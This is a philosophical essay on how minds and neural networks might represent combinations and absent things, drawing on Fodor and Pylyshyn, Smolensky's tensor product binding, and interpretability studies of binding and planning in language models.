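- There are logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- The system uses the representations for inference automatically, without the help of a natural language.
- Some symbols stand for abstract categories, such as bottles of no particular shape or colour.

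A picture of a golden mountain has no separate parts for the gold and the mountain, because the same patch of paint shows both. Yet it represents something that never existed, and Hume thought of ideas as rather like pictures. So being able to represent a golden mountain is not in itself evidence of a language of thought. Other kinds of content are harder to picture, and some are hard for any combinatorial theory to explain.

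### Gold and a mountain, active together

Suppose a system's representations of gold and of mountains are active at the same time. The system could be representing a golden mountain, a gold mine inside a mountain, a climber with a gold watch, or gold and mountains with no connection between them. The parts are the same in every case, so the content must depend on how they combine, which simultaneous activity doesn't determine.

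Association alone doesn't explain how someone can think of a golden mountain. If a prospector has often found gold in mountains, the idea of one may call up the idea of the other, but that gives him two ideas in a row, not the idea of a golden mountain. Hume's official theory allowed only association between ideas, but Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that he "cheated" by also relying on an imagination that could take ideas apart and recombine them.

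The problem is clearer with two objects. A golden mountain beside a green river involves the same four representations as a green mountain beside a golden river. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a proposal to solve the problem for sentences by building roles into the features, so that the thought that John loves Mary is the set of features John-as-agent, loves and Mary-as-patient. This distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but it doesn't distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because both have the same features.

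A system could even have a separate feature for each whole situation. With 100 names and 50 verbs, it would need 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 features for thoughts like "*a* loves *b*" and "*a* hates *b*", whereas a combinatorial system could build them all from 150 parts and a rule. The difference would be far greater for longer thoughts. A single feature for golden mountains would also be a simple representation, so on the combinatorial theory it would need contact with golden mountains, which don't exist, to get its content. The theory can explain thought about what doesn't exist only if the system has some way of *binding*, or keeping track of which part fills which role.

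### A wizard who never existed

"Radagast" names one particular wizard, which makes representing him harder to explain than representing a golden mountain. If the representation of Radagast is simple, it needs contact with Radagast, who doesn't exist. If it is complex, it is presumably a description, such as "a wizard who is a friend of birds and beasts". But two novelists who had never heard of each other could both invent a wizard who fits that description, and their readers would be thinking about two different characters.

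The description could instead mention the book, as in "the wizard whom Tolkien calls Radagast". This picks out the right character, and all its parts concern things a reader can have contact with. It seems to work for readers, and it might work for a language model trained on text about the books. It works less well for Tolkien, who must have been able to think about his wizard before there was a book to mention. Perhaps he was only combining general ideas at that stage, and there was no particular wizard yet for his thoughts to be about. If not, some names without bearers need an explanation that the combinatorial theory doesn't give.

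### A property that no recombination yields

David Armstrong's theory of possibility resembles Hume's theory of thought. Armstrong holds that the ways the world could have been are rearrangements of actual individuals and properties. Critics object that the world could have contained "alien" properties, which nothing actual has and no combination of actual properties would produce.

This is a serious objection to Armstrong, because his theory is supposed to cover everything that is possible, but a theory of representation doesn't have to make every possibility thinkable. Hume accepted that other creatures may have senses that people cannot conceive of. The phrase "a property unlike any that exists" combines ordinary parts, and it lets someone suppose that there are alien properties, but not think of any particular one.

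A better counterexample would be a thinker who forms a new simple idea. Hume himself describes a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. Hume thinks the man would notice a gap if he saw the other shades in order, and could imagine the missing one. Hume dismisses the case as too unusual to matter. But a system that represents colours as points in a space, with similar shades close together, can reach the missing shade by taking a point between its neighbours. Such a system can blend contents as well as join them, so it can produce some contents that are not made up of old ones. It still can't reach a property that would need a dimension the space doesn't have.

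### A mountain that is not golden

A picture of a grey mountain can leave out gold or goats without representing that they are absent. Porot and Mandelbaum make the same point by distinguishing a picture of a park with no rabbit in it from the statement that there is no rabbit in the park. A network has a similar difficulty if it can represent gold only through a feature that is either active or inactive. When the feature is inactive, the network may be representing that there is no gold, or it may not be representing anything about gold.

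The combinatorial theory can handle this by adding a part that means "not", which combines with a content to form one with the opposite truth value. The meaning of the whole then depends on which parts "not" applies to. For example, "not both golden and high" is true of a low golden mountain, while "not golden, but high" is false of it.

However, nothing in the world is an example of *not*, so this part couldn't have gotten its content from contact with examples. Porot and Mandelbaum say that logical operators have "purely functional meanings", which suggests that "not" gets its content from its role in inference. For example, a system that has "A or B" and "not A" might infer B. So the first step of the theory doesn't hold for every simple part. Most defenders of the theory can accept that, but Hume couldn't, because he wanted to trace every simple idea to experience.

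It is also hard to tell when a thinker has an operator for negation. A child who knows a toy is in one of two boxes, and sees that the first is empty, could use "or" and "not" to work out where it is. She could also just picture the first box empty and look in the other. Porot and Mandelbaum report that some researchers think infants have the operator by 12 months, while others say 17 to 19 months.

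### If Houston were the capital

One person falsely believes that Houston is the capital of Texas, and another knows that it isn't but supposes that it is. Their mental states have the same parts combined in the same way. Recombination explains what the second person supposes, but not how she can suppose it without believing it.

Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, studied this problem in children, who start to pretend between about 18 and 24 months. A child who treats a banana as a telephone must not learn that bananas are telephones. If pretending linked her idea of telephones to bananas the way ordinary perception links it to telephones, the idea would come to cover both. She would then also be unable to pretend, because she would think the banana really was a telephone. Leslie calls this representational abuse.

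In Leslie's model, a child who sees a banana copies her representation of it and puts the copy in something like quotation marks, a step he calls decoupling. The original still guides how she deals with the banana, while she can change the copy to "this banana is a telephone". A link called an anchor ties the copy to that particular banana. Another element records who is pretending, so she can also follow a game that someone else starts. Leslie (1994) gives the example of a mother who "PRETENDS (of) the banana (that) 'it is a telephone'".

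Leslie also explains how children draw conclusions within a game. A child who pretends that an empty cup contains tea can turn it over and pretend that the table is wet. She uses what she already knows about tipping over full cups, so she doesn't have to learn special rules for pretending. But a conclusion drawn from a premise inside the quotation marks has to stay inside them too, and she goes on believing that the table is dry.

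Counterfactual thinking needs the same protection. A system that supposes something false has to mark that content, and whatever it infers from it, as supposed, while its beliefs about the same things stay unchanged and keep guiding its actions. It may not need Leslie's whole apparatus for this. He thinks that even a solitary pretender represents herself *as pretending*, partly because the same ability would explain how a toddler understands that her mother is pretending when she talks into a banana. Friedman and Leslie (2007) defend this view against accounts that describe pretence purely in terms of behaviour. But a thinker who only had to keep her own suppositions apart from her beliefs could store the two in different places, without representing that she was supposing anything.

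Leslie's claim that decoupling suspends reference also seems too strong for counterfactuals. Someone might reason that if Houston were the capital of Texas, the capital would be near the Gulf coast, because Houston is near the Gulf coast. This reasoning works only if "Houston" stands for the same city in the supposition and in the belief. So the reasoner must be suspending her commitment to the truth of the supposition, while its parts keep their usual meaning. An anchor could restore the connection to Houston, as it does to the banana. But when a child pretends that there is a spoon on a bare table, her pretence is still about a spoon, even though she has nothing to anchor it to.

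Reasoning about a counterfactual requires two further steps that a game of pretend tea mostly doesn't. First, the thinker has to choose which of her beliefs to bring into the supposition. If she supposes that Houston is the capital, she should keep her belief about where Houston is on the map but leave out her belief that Austin is the capital. Leslie's rule about quotation marks doesn't specify which beliefs to keep. Second, she has to turn what she infers within the supposition into a conditional that she can store with her other beliefs. She actually believes that if Houston were the capital, the governor would work in Houston, so that claim can't stay inside the quotation marks.

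### Content for the parts

The combinatorial theory assumes that the parts have content. Fodor and Pylyshyn say so openly, since they and the connectionists agreed that there are representations and disagreed only about their structure. The theory therefore offers no argument against someone who doubts that inner states have content, as radical enactivists do about basic cognition.

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) separates the question of how the mind puts thoughts together from the question of how anything can have meaning at all. He illustrates the first with a skiing crab in a graduation gown, which readers can easily imagine although they have presumably never seen one. He thinks it is premature to tackle the second question for concepts before understanding the first. That is a sensible way to do psychology, but it doesn't help to decide whether a network's states have content.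 If a model's representation of gold is only about the word "gold", then combining it with one for "mountain" will produce something about words.

Gilbert Ryle's objection is more basic, because he denied that parts have a fixed content to contribute. As Russin and colleagues describe his view, a word's meaning depends on its use, which varies so much with context that the word doesn't contribute the same thing to every sentence. For example, a green apple has green skin, but a green pen may be one that writes in green.

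Fodor and Pylyshyn claim only that a word makes approximately the same contribution everywhere, and they think many apparent exceptions have other explanations. A good book and a good fight are good in different ways, but "good" could mean the same in both cases, that the thing satisfies whatever interest people take in things of that kind. They also argue that reasoning requires some stability. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" changed its meaning between the premises, it would be hard to see why the conclusion follows. This argument is convincing for "slower than", but it doesn't show that every concept is as stable.

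### Prototypes

Many psychologists have held that a concept is something like a description of a typical example, or prototype. On this view, a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is because it is closer to the prototype. But prototypes don't combine in any simple way. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, although it is neither a typical pet, like a dog, nor a typical fish, like a cod. If concepts are prototypes, the content of "pet fish" doesn't seem to come from the contents of "pet" and "fish".

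Shea distinguishes the store of information a person has about a category from the representation she uses to think about it, which gives her access to that store. The representations for "pet" and "fish" could then combine straightforwardly, so that "pet fish" applies to whatever is both a pet and a fish. Her expectation that a pet fish will be small and orange would come from elsewhere, such as her memories of people's living rooms. This defence works only if something other than the prototype gives "fish" its content, so it relies on the kind of theory that the combinatorial account leaves for others to provide.

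### Public language

Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence that thought is systematic comes largely from language. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", and since people use sentences to express thoughts, the thoughts must be systematic too. But perhaps only the sentences have this structure, and a person who has learned English can use it without having a similar structure in her head.

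Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that animals without language are systematic too. They find it implausible that someone could teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one in which the triangle is larger. They offer little evidence for this beyond saying that they are "prepared to bet" on it. Later researchers have looked for stronger evidence. Baboons keep track of a social hierarchy and can apparently add new members and levels to it. Porot and Mandelbaum cite this evidence but call it controversial. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for the language of thought in vision, infants and animals because public language can't be the explanation there.

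If this research succeeds, it will support the theory for living creatures but not for language models, because they learn everything from public language. English is systematic, so a network that predicts it well will usually handle "the girl loves John" if it handles "John loves the girl", whether or not its inner states share any parts. Evans's test with a new name would rule out the possibility that the network had only memorised a list of sentences. But it wouldn't show which patterns of activity were the parts, or how a network that works with long lists of numbers could record that the girl is the one who loves.

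## How a network can hold a combination of parts

Much interpretability research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, on which a model's activations at each position in a text are a sum of vectors, one for each active feature. Suppose a tiny network uses (1, 0) for John and (0, 1) for Mary. The sum is (1, 1) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", because the order of addition makes no difference. Adding a third vector for "loves" doesn't distinguish the sentences, since both contain the word.

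*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) makes the same point with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. Adding the features of the parts gives the same sum for both scenes, because a sum represents which things are present but not how they are related. A network that could only add features could therefore represent that gold and a mountain are present, but not that the mountain is golden.

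The network could instead use unrelated vectors for John-as-agent (as in "John loves Mary") and John-as-patient (as in "Mary loves John"), but it would then need a great many features. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that this also hides how the features are related, since nothing in the vectors would show that both are about John.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

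In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky showed how to build the pattern for John-as-agent from a filler vector, which represents John, and a role vector, which represents the role of agent. The network multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector. The products form a matrix with a row for each number in the filler vector and a column for each number in the role vector.

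Let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient are then these two matrices, and their sum stands for "John loves Mary":

```
John-as-agent     Mary-as-patient     John loves Mary
    1  0               0  0                1  0
    0  0               0  1                0  1
```

Doing the same with the names exchanged gives a different result:

```
Mary-as-agent     John-as-patient     Mary loves John
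    0  0               0  1                0  1
    1  0               0  0                1  0
```

The network retrieves the agent by multiplying the matrix by the vector for the agent role. In "John loves Mary", the first row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the second gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for John. The same multiplication on the other matrix gives (0, 1), the vector for Mary.

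This works so neatly because the two roles have nothing in common. If the patient role is (0.6, 0.8) instead, "John loves Mary" becomes:

```
    1    0
    0.6  0.8
```

Multiplying by the agent's vector now gives (1, 0.6), which is John plus 0.6 of Mary. Mary, the patient, appears in the answer because the two role vectors have a dot product of 0.6.

The network can still separate them using the same matrix. If it multiplies by (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0), the second row gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the answer is exactly John. Zhang and McCoy note that such vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning no role is a weighted sum of the others. With only two numbers per role, a third role can't be independent of the first two, so the network can't read all three without leakage, whatever vectors it uses.

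Roles such as agent and patient also can't keep the two clauses apart in a thought like "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". The network could multiply each pair again by a vector for its clause, but each multiplication makes the pattern larger. Just one turns two vectors of 1,000 numbers into a matrix of a million numbers. Wattenberg and Viégas call this "a cheat", and describe much of the later research as a bag of tricks for compressing the matrix back into a vector of the original length. The parts can be recovered from that vector only approximately.

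Wattenberg and Viégas also describe a method closer to how language models work. Before adding the vectors for John and Mary, the network applies a different fixed transformation to each, so the ordered pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By. Attention does something similar when it transforms information from other tokens and adds it to the residual stream, though they warn that the analogy isn't exact. For a fixed list of roles, the method is nearly equivalent to Smolensky's, because multiplying a filler by a given role and compressing the result in a fixed way is itself a fixed transformation of the filler.

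### Whether recoverable parts do any work

In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, the philosopher van Gelder distinguishes two ways of combining parts into a whole. In the classical style, which he calls concatenative, the whole contains its parts, the way a written sentence physically contains its words. In the style typical of neural networks, which he calls functional, there are reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering them, but the whole need not contain them.

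Smolensky's matrices can be of either kind. In the first matrix for "John loves Mary", the left column is John's vector and the right column is Mary's. In the matrix with overlapping roles, the columns are (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). Neither is John's vector, but the network can still compute it from the matrix.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted 1991), Fodor and McLaughlin argue that Smolensky's method can't explain systematic thought, because the parts of a tensor product don't occur until something recovers them, and what doesn't occur can't cause anything. A classical part, they stipulate, has to occur whenever the whole occurs, a point Aydede discusses in *Language of Thought*. They therefore present connectionists with a dilemma. If a network's processing doesn't respond to the parts of its representations, the network can't explain why thought is systematic.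 If it does, the network is only one way of building a classical language of thought.

Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, gives an unfriendly summary of Smolensky's reply. In this summary, the vectors encode classical trees, which are branching diagrams of how parts combine, and the trees "acausally" explain how concepts combine. The idea seems to be that activations and weights do all the causing, while the trees explain why so many different activations have such orderly effects. Fodor compares this to a free lunch. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, sides with Smolensky and argues that tensor products can account for systematic representation without implementing a classical system.

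Fodor is right that an explanation of behaviour has to connect with its causes somewhere, but a part can affect behaviour without being a separate item. Suppose we replace John-as-agent with Bill-as-agent in the matrix with the overlapping roles and leave Mary-as-patient alone. A network that reads the agent with (1, −0.75) will now get Bill and do whatever it does when Bill is the agent. By Geiger and colleagues' interventionist standard, the filler of the agent role is a cause of what the network does, even though no column contains it on its own.

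The other half of the dilemma matters less here because it threatens the claim that connectionism is a rival to the language of thought. A network that implemented a language of thought could still combine gold with a mountain, which is all the combinatorial theory needs. Smolensky's case has a bigger gap. He showed how a network *could* hold combinations, but nothing in the mathematics makes a trained network use the same vector for John in both roles.

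### Fitting fillers and roles to trained models

Zhang and McCoy looked for this structure in networks that nobody had designed to have it. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained a separate encoder to match its activations. The encoder received a list of fillers and roles, multiplied them as Smolensky proposed, and transformed the result. They started with small networks that had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. When they replaced a network's inner state with the encoder's output, the rest of the network still produced the correct sequence 99.97 per cent of the time on average.

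They then used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. In three language models of 8 to 20 billion weights, the encoder accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the activations at the full stop. In three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, it accounted for more than 90 per cent.

A further experiment tested whether this structure affects what a model writes. After "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a language model should continue with "linguist". Ordinary activation patching copies an activation from this prompt into a run with "actor" in place of "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the new activation from the difference that the encoder predicts when one word replaces another as subject. Across layers and positions, the calculated patches had nearly the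 same effects as the copied ones, with a correlation of at least 0.9998 in all three language models.

These figures are impressive, but the encoder has a lot of freedom. In the patching experiment it used 128 numbers per filler for only 82 different words, which is enough to give every word in every role its own vector, with nothing in common between "actor" as subject and "actor" as object. A good fit therefore shows that the activation is roughly a sum of contributions from each word in its role. Such a sum can distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor", but the combinatorial theory also requires the two contributions of "actor" to have something in common.

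Zhang and McCoy report a better test of this, which they call exploratory. They left some filler-role pairs out of the encoder's training, and the encoder still gave good approximations for those pairs. This would be hard to explain if a word's contributions in different roles were unrelated. But all their sentences have the same structure, and they told the encoder what the roles were.

### Cups, bowls and boxes

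Other researchers have studied how a model keeps track of facts it has just read. In "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", the model has to link the cup with blue. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Feng and Steinhardt found that language models attach matching vectors, called binding IDs, to each thing and its attribute. The cup and "blue" get one ID, and the bowl and "green" get another.

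*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a direct way to test for IDs. The prompt lists two pairs, each a thing and its attribute, then names one of the things, and the model has to give its attribute. The researchers average the model's activations over many questions about the first pair, and separately over many questions about the second. They then take the activation for a new question about the first pair, subtract the first average and add the second. If the model uses IDs, it should now answer with the attribute from the second pair. They calculate the averages from half of the names and test the swap on the other half, so the swap can't work by carrying over a particular name. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* reviews related studies in which researchers found that a small part of the activation space records the order of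 the things, and that changing the activation there made the model link a thing to a different attribute.

Models use more than position in a list to find an answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) compares three mechanisms. Suppose a prompt lists which box holds each of several foods, with the jam second, and ends with a question about where the jam is. A positional mechanism identifies the jam's group as the second and returns the box from that position. A lexical mechanism returns the box from the group that contains the word "jam". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer itself and points back to it, so it fails if researchers move the pointer to a prompt that doesn't contain the answer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds separate traces of the positional and lexical mechanisms in the vectors that attention compares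 to determine which tokens are relevant.

The positional mechanism does not seem to be enough on its own. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tested it in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, on lists of sentences like "John fills a cup with beer". The mechanism described the model well for groups at the beginning and end of the list, but much less well for those in the middle.

List order is a limited kind of role because it indicates only that two things belong together. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a richer kind. It identifies two directions in the activations, one that tracks the entity and one that tracks the relation. The researchers moved the activation to 10,000 different points on the plane that these directions form. The plane was divided into a grid of cells, one for each pairing of an entity with a relation, and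 the model's predicted attribute changed at the cell boundaries. This is close to what we would expect from Smolensky's method, because the entity and the relation vary separately and each pairing has its own place.

A network can also have trouble holding several links at one position. *Slot Machines* (2026) studies cases where a single token, such as "food", has to carry both the fact that Alice prepares it and the fact that Bob eats it. The older and smaller models in the study held information about more than one person at a single token, but struggled with a task that seemed to need several links there at once. Newer frontier models could do the task, perhaps because they have better ways of binding.

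All these tasks are simple. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which studies how a model updates its links when two boxes swap contents, allows only one swap and names its boxes by letter. It also notes that the circuits it found may leave out backup components. The prompts name everything the model has to link, which is a more important limitation for absent targets. If a model combines Texas with something on a prompt that mentions only Dallas, at least one of the parts has to come from its weights. These experiments don't test whether the same mechanisms work in that case.

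The IDs are unusual parts because they link other parts without describing them, as a cloakroom number links a coat to its owner. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that an ID may have no interpretation in terms of the model's inputs or outputs. This is compatible with the combinatorial theory, which already required a way of combining parts as well as the parts themselves. But researchers who look only for features they can name might find "cup", "bowl", "blue" and "green" and miss the IDs that link each object to its properties.

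### One concept, several features

Binding can also make researchers find too many features. Suppose a network records an ordered pair as x + Ay, leaving the first item unchanged and applying a transformation A to the second. If A is random, the vector for John as the second item will point in a direction almost unrelated to the vector for John as the first. A sparse autoencoder would then learn two features, with nothing to indicate that both concern John, and a network with 500 concepts would seem to have 1,000. Wattenberg and Viégas, who describe this problem, call the duplicates "echo" features.

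Even in compressed form, Smolensky's method could give each *pair* of concepts its own direction, so 1,000 concepts could produce a million features. Many of these pairs would hardly ever occur in the autoencoder's training data. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", whose parts might be common enough for the autoencoder to find while the combination is too rare. They call features that researchers would miss this way "dark matter". A feature for a golden mountain seems a good candidate. If so, failing to find it would be poor evidence that the model can't represent a golden mountain.

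Echoes could also mislead people who intervene on a network. Suppose each position holds information about its own word and, through A, about the word before it. Researchers who want to detect toxic language might train a probe on the last word of each prompt. That word is usually harmless, so the probe would pick up the echo from the previous word. If they subtract the echo, the model may keep writing toxic text because its next word depends more on the other copy. Likewise, if changing a "Texas" direction doesn't change a model's answer, the researchers may have changed the wrong copy.

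Wattenberg and Viégas describe these arguments as conjectural. Zhang and McCoy provide some indirect support. They used their encoder to build a sparse autoencoder with a separate feature for each word in each role, such as "actor" as subject and "actor" as object, and it reconstructed the activations well. But they chose this list of features themselves, and when they trained ordinary autoencoders without it, the learned features matched it less closely in all six models. So a dictionary with echoes can describe these models, but this doesn't show that an autoencoder trained without the list would learn one.

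### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought needs systematic *representations*. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that most tests of neural networks measure systematic *behaviour* instead, and that these tests are often less demanding than they seem.

The tests are graded on a scale Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic system can handle new combinations of familiar words, as long as each word appears in a position it also had in training. A quasi-systematic system can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system can understand words in positions they never had in training, so it could understand "John loves Mary" even if "Mary" had appeared only as the subject.

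Strong systematicity is very hard to test in large commercial models because outsiders don't know what was in the training text. For example, Houston was the capital of the Republic of Texas in the late 1830s, so the training text probably included sentences that put the two in these roles. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims about strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

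Failure can be as hard to interpret as success. COGS, a benchmark on which models translate English sentences into logical formulas, seemed to show that networks cope badly with new sentence structures. Other researchers changed the format of the formulas without changing their meaning, and the same models did much better. Decoding can have the opposite effect and make a model look more capable than it is. Vegner and colleagues describe a study in which Kobayashi and others could decode a task's hidden variables from a model's activations, but the model got unfamiliar combinations wrong because it didn't use those variables.

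Vegner and colleagues conclude that the evidence for systematic representations in language models is mixed. They count the binding vectors as a possible mechanism for systematicity, but point out that one of the main studies used sentences with verbs whose subject and object can't be swapped. That study therefore couldn't test the case of John and Mary.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more negative verdict after re-examining a network that Lake and Baroni had trained on thousands of tiny invented languages. In each language, made-up words stood for colours or for operations such as repeating something twice, and the network had to work out the rules from a few examples. Lake and Baroni presented its success as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 test languages had a combination of operations that had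 already occurred in training, ignoring which word stood for what. The network's accuracy on its three worst languages was only 41, 52 and 54 per cent, and in one of them it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice".

The overlap with the training data is a serious problem for Lake and Baroni's claim. The errors are weaker evidence against it because Woydt and colleagues selected the worst cases, and people also make mistakes on similar puzzles. If Vegner and colleagues are right, wrong answers from one small network can't show that it lacks systematic representations, let alone that neural networks in general do.

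### Codes in the weights

Most of the research so far looks at activations. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) try to use a network's weights alone to work out what it computes, without running it. They study networks that learn Boolean expressions, which are built from "and", "or" and "not" and are either true or false.

In their main example, a network has to detect when inputs 3 and 6 are both on, where on is 1 and off is 0. It assigns this combination a code, which is a set of neurons, in this case neurons 4 and 10. Inputs 3 and 6 each have a weight of 1 to these two neurons and 0 to all others. Each of the two neurons then computes

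ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1)

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. If both inputs are on, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one is on, the result is 0.

Each combination of inputs has its own code, and these codes share neurons. Suppose the code for inputs 2 and 4 is neurons 4 and 7, and the code for inputs 3 and 6 is neurons 4 and 10. If inputs 2 and 3 are on but 4 and 6 are off, neuron 4 receives a 1 from each active input and becomes active, although neither combination is present. Neurons 7 and 10 stay at zero, and the next layer can ignore a code when only half of it is active. As long as the codes don't overlap much, the network can represent more combinations than it has neurons. Neuron 4 would seem to respond to an arbitrary mixture of things if we looked at it alone.

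Adler and colleagues call this feature channel coding. To find the codes, they record only whether each weight is positive, negative or zero. If the weights from two inputs have the same pattern, the network is probably combining those inputs. They had already proved that such a network could work, and then asked whether ordinary training would produce one.

Adler and colleagues found that it did, mostly in networks with a single hidden layer. These networks had learned expressions made of several "ands" joined by "or", with and without "not", and a one-dimensional version of a vision task. For the vision task and the expressions without "not", they could extract the complete set of codes. The patterns occurred far more often than they would by chance, and emerged gradually during training. When the expressions became too long for the available neurons, the codes no longer fit and the networks'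 accuracy broke down. Adler and colleagues also have a proposal for deeper networks, but call their results on it "somewhat limited". A later version of the paper has the more modest title *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*.

This is a more complete account of a network than anyone has given for a language model, but it is combinatorial in a different sense from the theory in which complex contents come from simpler ones. Adler and colleagues combine neurons. The code for "3 and 6" doesn't have one part for input 3 and another for input 6, because both inputs feed the same neurons. Adler and colleagues themselves say that a code is somewhat unrelated to its function. If input 3 meant gold and input 6 meant a mountain, the code would become active whenever both were present, whether or not the mountain was golden. The network could avoid this with inputs that already specified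 roles, but then the binding would have happened before the network computed the code.

The code also doesn't determine what its inputs represent. If input 3 meant a fever and input 6 a rash, a doctor could use the same weights to look for measles. Someone who has read all the codes knows exactly how the output depends on the inputs, but not whether the output is about mountains or a disease.

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argue in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that a vector gets its meaning from its role in a computation. For example, a computer can store a fraction as a pair of numbers (a, b). The rule for addition, rather than anything in the pair itself, makes a the numerator, since it takes (a, b) and (c, d) to (ad + cb, bd). With this rule (1, 2) plus (1, 3) is (5, 6), just as a half plus a third is five sixths. This explains how a computation can give its parts a structure,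 but it doesn't determine whether (1, 2) stands for half a pizza or half a dollar. The first matrix for "John loves Mary" has the same limitation. If (1, 0) stood for Houston, (0, 1) for Texas, and the two roles for a capital and its state, the same four numbers would represent Houston as the capital of Texas. To tell which meaning the matrix has, we would have to look at what makes the network produce those vectors and what it does with them afterwards.

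## Inner states about things the prompt does not mention

Lindsey and colleagues traced the causes and effects of the inner states that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer the Dallas prompt with "Austin".

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the main steps that lead from a particular prompt to a particular output. Its nodes are features, and its arrows show which features affect which others. To draw it, they built a replacement model that uses learned features in place of the original model's MLP neurons. The replacement model copies the original's attention patterns for the prompt, so the graph does not explain them. "Error nodes" make up any remaining difference between its activations and the original's. They then deleted the nodes and arrows that contributed little to the output, grouped features with related meanings by hand, and labelled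 the groups.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, which combine with the "capital" features to activate a group labelled "say Austin". The model also has a shortcut to "Austin" that doesn't go through "Texas". So it seems both to use "Texas" as an intermediate step and to have learned to complete prompts like this one with "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues also tested the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" made the "Texas" features less active but hardly changed a group labelled "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" made the "say a capital" features less active but hardly changed the "Texas" features.

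"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also describes replacing the model's "Texas" features with those of another state, on a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found a group of "California" features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The features for some places that were not US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

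These results partly meet the conditions for content. The "Texas" features carry information about Texas on a prompt that doesn't name it, and changing them changes the answer in the way their label predicts. The swap also shows what an error would look like, since "Sacramento" would be correct if Dallas were in California. But the researchers caused this error. An error the model made by itself would be better evidence, such as "Texas" features becoming active on a prompt about Tulsa and leading to "Austin". The evidence of use is also narrow. Every version of the prompt asks for a capital, so a state that only selected a capital city could produce the same results.

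Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. They also warn that some of the effects they measured on other features were bound to agree with the graph because of how they carried out the interventions, so they give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

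Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated both. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line.

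When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", taken from another poem, the probable last word changed. This worked only at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote towards "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" and "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tool missed some features.

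At the line break, the model has not yet written "rabbit", and it never writes "habit". The features carry information about how the line may end, and the model clearly uses them, but it is harder to see how they could be wrong. A plan can go unfulfilled without being mistaken about anything, so "habit" wasn't an error just because the model wrote "rabbit". An error would be easier to identify if the model had selected "hunger" as a rhyme for "grab it", because rhyming sets a standard that "hunger" doesn't meet.

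The plan also seems to be about a word, since animals don't rhyme, though one published example makes this less clear. When the researchers injected "rabbit" into a poem about rain, the line ended "like a timid hare". We might expect this if the feature concerned the animal, but not if it were a plan to write the word "rabbit". But this is only one line, and "rabbit" and "hare" occur in such similar contexts that making one more likely could easily make the other more likely too.

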